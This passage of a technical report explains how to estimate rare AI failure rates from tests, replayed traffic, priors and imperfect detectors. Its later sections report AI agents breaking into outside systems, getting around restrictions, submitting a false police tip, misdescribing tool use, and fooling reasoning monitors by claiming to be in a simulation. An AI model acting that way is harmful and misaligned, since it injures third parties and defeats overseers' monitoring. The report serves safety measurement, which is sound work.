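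The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody has died. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Deaths count no matter who caused the crash, because the human rate includes every road death. Waymo's safety update of June 2026 combines fatal crashes with those causing serious injury, so its headline comparison can't show whether Waymo has met the requirement. Strictly, one version of the software would also have to drive all of the miles, on a mix of roads like the one the human rate is based on.

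### Repeated and similar tests

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. AI developers often break this assumption by asking a model the same question several times. Repeats are needed to measure consistency, but they improve an estimate of the failure rate less than the same number of new questions would.

Let *m* be the number of tests in a group, such as ten attempts at one question, and let *r* be the correlation between the results of any two tests in the group. If *r* is 0, the attempts are uncorrelated. If *r* is 1, all attempts at a question succeed or all fail. Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0, and call the variance of one result *v*. The total for *m* independent tests has variance *mv*. Correlation adds *rv* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the variance

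*mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, a term from survey statistics. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative. With 1,000 questions, ten attempts at each and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 10,000 tests are as informative as about 1,800 independent ones.

| 10,000 tests made up of | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 | Worth if *r* = 1 |
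|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions, once each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 questions, 10 times each | 10,000 | 1,818 | 1,000 |
| 100 questions, 100 times each | 10,000 | 198 | 100 |

Repeating the same questions soon stops helping. With 1,000 questions and *r* = 0.5, no number of repeats can make the total worth more than 2,000 independent tests.

Testers who have seen no failures have no data from which to estimate *r*. They can borrow a value from earlier tests of a similar system, but it is safer to count only the distinct questions. If the assistant answers 6,000 questions ten times each without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 20,000 when applied to all 60,000 answers, but a more cautious 1 in 2,000 when applied to the 6,000 questions.

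The chemical-label test by Tunctürk and colleagues is an extreme case. For each substance with several hazard statements, their smallest model failed either every run or none, so *r* was 1. Treating the 70 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 55% for its failure rate. Counting each of the seven substances as a single result gives 10% to 82%.

Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable runs across three models, but the runs covered only nine substances, so they estimated that these amounted to between 9 and 267 independent tests. When they repeated their analysis by substance, the upper end of the estimated range for the best model, GPT-5-mini, rose from 3.6% to 33.5%. They could no longer distinguish that model's performance from that of a majority vote of all three.

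Tests can be correlated without being identical. Fifty questions written from one template may all touch the same weakness, as may questions about one drug leaflet or miles driven on one stretch of road. Whatever the tests share defines the group. They can also share a software version, so 60,000 questions asked on an ordinary day amount to a single test for catching a faulty update.

### Extra variation in road records

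Live records have the same weakness, and correcting for it can change a conclusion. Pan and colleagues reanalysed California test-driving records, which list *disengagements*, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. For each company, they fitted a steady monthly change in disengagements per mile, at first assuming that the monthly counts followed a Poisson distribution.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month | Variation relative to Poisson |
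|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |

The last column would be close to 1 if the events were independent and the trend were steady. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have in that case, perhaps because events came in clusters or because the cars and routes changed. The ratio works like a design effect, so Waymo's 224 events gave about as much information as 110 independent ones.

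To allow for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues multiplied each standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by the square root of the ratio. This reduced Waymo's apparent improvement from 1.9 standard errors to 1.3, too small to distinguish from no change. They recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Pony AI's counts were even more erratic, but its decline was steep enough to remain clear after the correction, as was Cruise's. Zoox had driven few miles and showed no clear trend.

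Mileage explains why the companies rank differently by count and by rate. Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox fewer than 100,000.

Even the rates don't rank the companies by safety, because they count disengagements rather than crashes. Safety drivers who take over at the first sign of trouble raise the count, and the hazards they miss aren't recorded.

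## Estimating failures too rare to show up in tests

The pharmacy assistant answers 730 million questions a year. Even 60,000 test questions without a failure support only an upper limit of 1 in 20,000 on the failure rate, which would still allow 36,500 failures a year. To estimate rarer failures, a developer needs information beyond a count of passes and failures. This can come from how close the system came to failing on each question, records of real use, tests on unusually hard cases, or what engineers knew before testing began.

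### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer 99 times and a harmful one the hundredth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. This probability shows how close the query came to failing, which a single pass-or-fail result cannot show.

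1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst one should have roughly the score that only 1 query in 100,000 reaches. Convert that score back to a probability.

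The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. The highest values in large samples often follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution. At its upper end, each equal increase in score cuts the share of queries scoring higher by the same factor. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern in language models but don't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

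In an invented example, testers measure the chance that the pharmacy assistant gives a dangerous dose for each of 1,000 questions. The highest chance is 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000. If the testers had asked each question once, they would probably have seen no dangerous answers. The line here runs through just those two points to keep the arithmetic short.

| Share of questions at least this risky | Chance of a dangerous answer | Score | Basis |
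|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 180 | −1.64 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 49 | −1.36 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 18 | −1.07 | Forecast |

Each row adds 0.29 to the score. The developer should therefore expect 100,000 questions to include one that gets a dangerous answer about 2% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the data. If the highest measured chance had been 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be about 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 49. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

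Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous technical information, with 100,000 machine-written queries on each of 19 topics. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with what happened on up to 90,000 other queries. They also tried a simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

The paper's forecast for the single worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they falsely reassure developers. The paper also reports that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the true risk, but it doesn't specify the measure of risk. The results with 1,000 test queries show how the errors vary between three measures.

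| What the method forecast | Average error, line through the highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 22-fold | 210-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer if each query is asked once | 19-fold | 330-fold |

These are average errors on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts are within a factor of ten, so a 22-fold average error for the worst query means that some misses were very large. The method is better for estimating whether a risk is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 than for setting a rate in a contract.

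Measuring a tiny probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so in most of these experiments the researchers instead calculated the chance of one specified harmful answer directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. This misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment that did use repeated sampling, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

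The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test sample. The pharmacy assistant's 730 million questions would be 730,000 times the size of a 1,000-question test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they didn't have the computing budget to check.

### When later queries differ from the test queries

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the experiments varied only the number of queries. In practice the mix of queries also changes, for example when a new medicine is released, flu season starts, or users notice that the assistant has improved and start asking it harder questions.

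In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Some of these small changes in wording shifted the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, in one case raising it from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700.

Attackers try many wordings, keep the ones that work and use them again, so their queries don't resemble a random sample of ordinary traffic. In the example above, someone who finds the question with the 2% chance and asks it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A developer can make a separate forecast from a sample of attacks, but it covers only the kinds of attack in the sample. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and suggest updating forecasts during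 live use to keep up with changes.

### Replaying past traffic

A developer that already runs a service can take its test queries from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI picks conversations with the current model at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, OpenAI grades live replies in the same way to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

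Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When asked to label conversations, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the conventional test material.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for replay, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically come out as about 7 or 15. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times between releases, replay also correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). This comparison slightly overstates replay's advantage, because three of the existing test's six misses were ties in which it found no failures by either model. Without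 those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7 of 10.

A forecast can get the direction of a change right and still be far off on the rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, but replay predicted 20.2.

Assuming that the new model will have the old model's failure rates was hard to improve on. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but had no better an average score. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which categories' rates will change that much.

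The largest prediction error was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

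OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning the researchers filed them before seeing the results. The paper describes two sets of forecasts. The team filed the first on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the method after release and filed the second on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team made the second set without seeing the results, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

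Replay makes test queries more representative, but the sample can still be too small to catch rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the pharmacy assistant would still have 3,650 failures a year. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage, so a developer could replay real traffic and then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to estimate rarer failures.

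Outsiders rarely have access to a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. Public data can therefore give outsiders a rough check.

### Testing hard conditions and weighting the results

Engineers often run components under extra heat or load so that failures show up sooner. Pan and colleagues list equivalents for AI, such as heavier use, deliberately misleading inputs and injected errors. Failure rates in stress tests can be far higher than in normal use. On OpenAI's difficult prompts, for example, GPT-5.1 produced hateful content 15.9% of the time, about 400 times its rate in live replies. To estimate the normal rate, testers have to weight each condition by its share of real use, as they would with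 an operational profile.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 questions to the pharmacy assistant concerns a child with kidney disease, and that the assistant gets 1% of these wrong. A random test of 60,000 questions would include only about 60 of them, and more likely than not the assistant would answer all 60 correctly. A test of 10,000 questions about children with kidney disease would find about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate at between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. Since these questions are 1 in 1,000 of the total, a 1% failure rate on them adds about 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate, or 7,300 failures a year.

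The result depends on the weight being right. If 3 in 1,000 questions are of this kind, rather than 1 in 1,000, the true figure is three times as high. The other 999 in 1,000 questions are a bigger problem. If testers check 50,000 of them and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for those questions is still 6 in 100,000, six times what the hard questions contribute. Stress tests measure known hazards well, but they can't lower the bound on the overall rate unless there is other evidence that ordinary questions are safer.

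A related technique, *importance sampling*, applies the weights to a model's answers instead of its questions. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 if not, *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and *Q*(*x*) is the altered model's. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

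On small open models, this technique matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It could replace the shortcut that Jones and colleagues used, because it counts every wording that the grader marks as harmful. But it requires access to the model's internals, and it will tend to underestimate the risk if the altered model rarely gives some of the harmful answers that the original can give. It also does not account for which questions people will ask. Williams and colleagues propose addressing that by replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the uneven selection.

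### Adding evidence from before the test

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have records of an earlier version, results on similar tasks, expert judgment, or a safeguard such as a simple program that blocks any drug dose outside the range on the label. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. It starts from a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates those probabilities as results come in.

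Failure rates from an earlier version of a model provide only a loose prior for the new version's rates. In the replay study, 11 of 20 failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Few engineers could justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, for example that they are 80% sure the rate is no higher than 1 in a million. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applied the method to driverless cars.

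Let *c* be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and let the developer's claim be that it is at most *p*, a higher figure. The least favourable prior puts probability *c* on a rate of exactly *ε*, where a good system has its lowest chance of passing. It puts the rest just above *p*, where a bad system has its highest chance of passing. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

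*c*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*c*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The table applies this formula to a claim of 1 in 20,000, with *ε* set at 1 in a million.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60,000 |
| 80% | 32,000 |
| 90% | 15,000 |
| 95% | None |

An engineer who starts with 50% confidence needs as many tests as the rule of three requires, while one who starts with 80% needs about half as many. Someone who is already 95% sure needs no tests, as the last row shows, which is why critics say the claim rests on the prior. The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the engineers leave unspecified, but it accepts their stated beliefs without checking them.

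*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that deals with doubts about the prior by using a range of priors and reporting the resulting range of estimates. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 flips. One common prior gives an estimate of 0.36 for the chance of heads, and the full range of priors gives estimates from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't match the priors it lists.

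HIP-LLM also groups related tasks, such as two kinds of programming, so that results on one inform the estimate for the other. This grouping helps most when some kinds of task have few test results. The method then weights each kind of task by its share of use and can estimate the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. It assumes that tasks are independent. The demonstration used benchmarks on which models scored between 42% and 91%, so it doesn't show how well the method would estimate very rare failures.

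The chemical-label test by Tunctürk and colleagues, which used HIP-LLM, shows how much the prior can affect the estimate. On substances with one hazard statement, their best model had no failures in 20 runs, and its estimated failure rate ranged from 0.1% to 7.6% depending on the prior. Their weakest model also had no failures in 20 runs, but its estimates went as high as 13.7% because it had done badly on the other substances.

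These ranges show how the average estimate changes with the prior. They aren't confidence intervals, because they leave out the uncertainty from having only 20 runs. The ordinary 95% upper bound for no failures in 20 independent tests is 14%, nearly twice the top of the best model's range.

Prior evidence can reasonably replace part of a long test, but, as Littlewood and Strigini also found, it can't replace most of one unless the prior is already almost as strong as the claim. A developer who uses a prior should therefore state it, give the evidence for it, and show the result for a more sceptical reader. In the table above, a regulator who starts out 50% confident would want four times as many tests as a developer who starts out 90% confident.

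## Measuring failures in live use

Once the pharmacy assistant is in service, its operator no longer has to forecast failures and can count them instead. But the assistant answers 14 million questions a week, and a pharmacist who checks one answer a minute gets through about 100,000 a year. The operator therefore has to estimate the total from a small number of checked answers:

1. Log every question, with the time and the version of the model, instructions and tools that handled it.
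2. Draw a random sample of answers and have pharmacists grade them against the written failure definition.
3. Search the remaining answers for rare failures with an automatic detector, and have pharmacists check a random sample of what it flags.
4. Correct the result for the mistakes of the detector and the graders.
5. Publish the estimate with an interval, the dates and the versions it covers.

The denominator of the failure rate comes from the log, which should include questions that got no answer, since a crash can be a failure too. Pan and colleagues suggest public registries of how many copies of a system are running and how many hours or tool calls they have completed.

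User complaints can't replace the random sample, because a patient who gets a wrong dose often doesn't know it. However, random sampling works well only for fairly common failures. If the assistant fails once in 10,000 answers, a weekly sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing no failures. A sample with no failures would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 670.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong about rare failures

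Suppose the operator has a detector that catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. In a week with 1,400 failures, it produces these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,260 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Good answers | 13,999 | 13,984,601 | 13,998,600 |
| Total | 15,259 | 13,984,741 | 14,000,000 |

Only 1,260 of the 15,259 flags, about 8%, are correct. There are 10,000 times as many good answers as bad ones, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. An operator who reported the flagged share as the failure rate would overstate it 11-fold.

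The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Let *f* be the flagged share, *s* the detection rate (the share of failures that the detector catches) and *a* the false-alarm rate (the share of good outputs that it flags). If the true failure rate is *p*, flags come from both groups:

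*f* = *sp* + *a*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Here that is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000. The operator has to estimate *s* and *a* from a calibration set of answers that people have already graded.

The correction makes little difference when failures are common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), researchers looked for security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Their detector flagged 26.1% of skills. It missed 17.5% of the flawed skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the sound ones, but the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, so the formula raised the figure only to 26.5%.

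When failures are rare, the result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. In the table, the pharmacy detector's flagged share and detection rate stay fixed at 0.109% and 90%.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected failures per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 |
| 0.05% | 6.6 |
| 0.09% | 2.1 |
| 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 0.11% | −0.1 |

By comparison, lowering the assumed detection rate from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 1.0 to 1.1. The estimate in the last row is negative, which is impossible for a failure rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative result whenever the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate. A negative result shows that the false-alarm estimate is too imprecise for this calculation, not that the system never fails.

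To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, pharmacists would have to grade about 384,000 good answers, which would take one person nearly four years. Even then, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.11%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.1 per 10,000.

Medical researchers faced the same problem in a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara, where 1.5% of people tested positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020) recalculated the intervals for prevalence, allowing for uncertainty in the test's error rates. When only 371 samples were available to estimate the false-alarm rate, all but one of the methods gave an interval that included zero. The methods largely agreed when 3,324 samples were available.

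Published intervals can also be too narrow. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) simulated surveys in which 1% of people had antibodies and the test was 99% accurate for people with and without them. Only 59% of the 200 intervals contained the true value, though 95% should have. The method also reweighted the sample to match the population, so the 59% figure doesn't apply to every use of the correction.

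### Checking the flags instead

The operator can estimate the number of detected failures without knowing the false-alarm rate by having pharmacists check a random sample of flags. If they check 1,000 of the week's 15,259 flags, they will find about 83 real failures in 17 hours of work. Scaling up to all the flags gives about 1,260 detected failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,000 to 1,520.

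The number of failures that the detector missed is harder to estimate. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged answers would very probably contain none of the 140, and finding none would only rule out totals above about 21,000 missed failures a week. If the sample did contain one, it would count as about 7,000 missed failures and raise the estimate more than sixfold.

A method that takes less work is to plant known failures in the detector's input, out of users' sight, and count how many it flags. If it flags 90 of 100, dividing 1,260 by 0.9 gives an estimated 1,400 failures. Combining the uncertainty from both steps gives an interval of about 1,100 to 1,700, so the operator can publish a rate of 1.0 per 10,000 answers, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.2.

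This method works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge monitoring transaction agents in live service and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If the pharmacy detector caught only 20% of real failures, 1,260 detected failures would mean 6,300 in total, or 4.5 per 10,000. In one part of the study, the judge flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero can't be used to estimate the true rate unless people have also checked some of the conversations.

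*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). Without the detection rate of Anthropic's monitor, this figure shows only how often the monitor raised a flag. Even if the figure is accurate, it allows up to 100 cases per million completions.

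The interval also has to allow for failures that come in groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this, for an AI classifier that judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The researchers used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly redraws a sample from the data and recalculates the result. They redrew whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related, and also redrew the classifier's error rates. The spread of the results over 10,000 rounds gave the interval. A pharmacy operator could similarly redraw whole days.

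A bootstrap can't correct for calibrating on a different kind of data from the data being measured. The researchers calibrated the classifier on comparisons that involved AI reviewers, then applied the same error rates to pairs of human reviewers. They called this plausible but untested. An operator takes a similar risk by calibrating a detector on English questions and using it on Spanish ones.

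### OpenAI's figures on mental health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users showed signs of a mental health crisis and how much the chatbot's answers to them had improved. More than 170 clinicians helped, including by writing ideal answers and rating ChatGPT's actual ones.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
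|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Undesired responses on hard tests, before and after | 73% → 8% | 23% → 9% | 50% → 3% |
| Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The top two rows describe users, not failures by ChatGPT. A person who mentions suicidal plans and gets a good answer is part of the 0.15%. A headline that presents 0.15% as the share of users whom ChatGPT failed would therefore be wrong. The failure rate is a product of two numbers:

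bad responses per message = share of messages showing signs × share of those answered badly

About 500 in a million messages would show signs of suicidal thinking. If ChatGPT answered 1% of them badly, that would be 5 bad responses, and 10% would be 50. OpenAI announced a 65% drop in undesired responses compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5, but didn't give the rate in live use before or after the drop. It later claimed a 71% drop in flagged health responses, again without giving the rates.

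OpenAI chose the conversations in its hard tests, more than 1,000 for each topic, because they were likely to draw bad responses. It warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic, so they don't support a claim that ChatGPT answers 9% of suicidal users badly. Hard tests are still good for comparing versions, because a model that gets nearly everything right on an easy test has little room to show improvement.

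The user and message figures for suicide also measure slightly different things. The 0.15% is the share of users who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% is the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show how many such messages each user sends. The three topics also overlap, so adding the columns would count some people twice.

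OpenAI acknowledged that detection is difficult, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The share of messages showing signs of psychosis or mania is the same, 0.01%. OpenAI also said that small differences in method could change the figures considerably and that future figures might not be comparable. The announcement gives neither the detector's error rates nor an uncertainty interval for any of the shares, so the 0.01% is best read as a rough indication of scale.

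This problem affects the relative improvements less. Suppose half of the flagged conversations are false alarms in which nobody is in distress, and ChatGPT answers all of those acceptably. The measured share of bad responses would be half the true share both before and after the update, so the measured percentage fall would equal the true one. This holds only if the detector and the mix of conversations stayed the same.

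Clinicians who rated the same response agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert judgments are uncertain. If each response had a correct rating, and clinicians made errors independently and equally often on desirable and undesirable responses, each clinician would be wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. That error rate is far too high for single ratings to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Under the same assumptions, taking the majority view of three clinicians would cut an error rate of 15% to about 6%. An operator can also publish a stricter count of responses that every rater rejected.

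### Anthropic's searches for unintended actions

Failures by AI agents are harder to search for, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the results of two searches in the autumn of 2026.

In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of model runs) that it believed might have involved internet access. The scan left out some transcripts that did involve internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, and one of them contained the fourth incident, from January.

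Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs, but the failure rate depends on the choice of denominator. If each run is one transcript, the first scan found six failures in 141,000 runs, or about 1 in 24,000. The wider search found seven in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many runs that had little chance to attack an outside system. A fair denominator would be the number of security exercises with open internet access.

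Neither figure includes failures that the searches missed, and the worst failures may be harder to find than the others. When Anthropic tested newer monitors on the incidents, the monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident that concerned the company most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and its repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitors too. Another set of monitors would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Even if those three were a random sample, that result would be consistent with any true detection rate from 9% to 99%.

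The October review, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dealt with less severe behaviour. It sorts the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool

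Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact. It left out the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. To calculate a failure rate from these cases, a reader would need to know how many runs could have produced such actions and what share of those actions the search would have caught.

Detecting a failure in live use can take more than two months. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police hadn't known about the tip until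 then because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A count for July published before late September would have missed this failure. The operator should therefore report when the search ended alongside any count of rare failures, and revise the count as older cases turn up. Planted failures can also help by showing how long the monitoring takes to find them.

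The instructions were also incomplete. Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, giving out personal data, opening or using accounts, and sending anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A detector that looked only for breaches of those instructions could have classed the tip as acceptable. Bot Mutiny reports that after the review, Anthropic built tools that blocked every case it had described. This shows that the tools catch known cases, but measuring their detection rate on new ones requires testing them on cases the developers haven't seen.

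### When old evidence expires

Records from live use describe the version of the system that produced them. The reliability case for the pharmacy assistant already requires retesting after any change to the model, its instructions or its drug database, but different changes affect different parts of the evidence.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | All failure rates, and the detector's error rates | Start a new count and recalibrate the detector |
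| New instructions or tool | Failure rates on the questions it affects | Retest those questions and spot-check the rest |
| New users | The mix of questions | Reweight the old results and test new kinds of question |
| New attack | Any rate measured on ordinary traffic | Test the attack and report its success rate separately |
| Revised drug label | The answer key | Regrade answers about that drug |

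Some systems change without a release. For example, an assistant that stores lessons from past conversations can behave differently a month later. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version, with its own tests and monitoring.

Attackers can make a measured failure rate out of date faster than anything else can. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to an unusual wording that nobody has used yet, that failure adds nothing to last month's rate. Once someone posts the wording online, thousands of people may use it in a day. The failure rate would then rise, even though the model hasn't changed and the old measurement was correct for the old traffic.

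The detector's error rates can also go out of date, sometimes without anyone noticing. Suppose the operator gives half of the traffic to a new model for a week and compares the number of flags each model gets. If both models fail once in 10,000 answers, each gets about 7,630 flags. If the new model fails twice as often, it gets about 8,260, a difference of five standard errors. But it would also get about 8,260 if its failure rate were unchanged and its writing style raised the false-alarm rate from 0.100% to 0.109%. Pharmacists can tell these explanations apart by checking a sample of flags from each model.

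### Monitoring without constant false alarms

An operator who tests every week for a rise in failures will eventually see one by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

*Sequential tests* allow for repeated looks at the data. One kind works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. In a normal week, about 8.3% of the pharmacy detector's flags are real failures. If the assistant's failure rate doubled, this would rise to about 15.3%. Call the normal share *q*₀ and the higher share *q*₁. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each checked flag:

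- multiply by *q*₁/*q*₀, or about 1.85, if the flag is a real failure
- multiply by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀), or about 0.92, if it is a false alarm

If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

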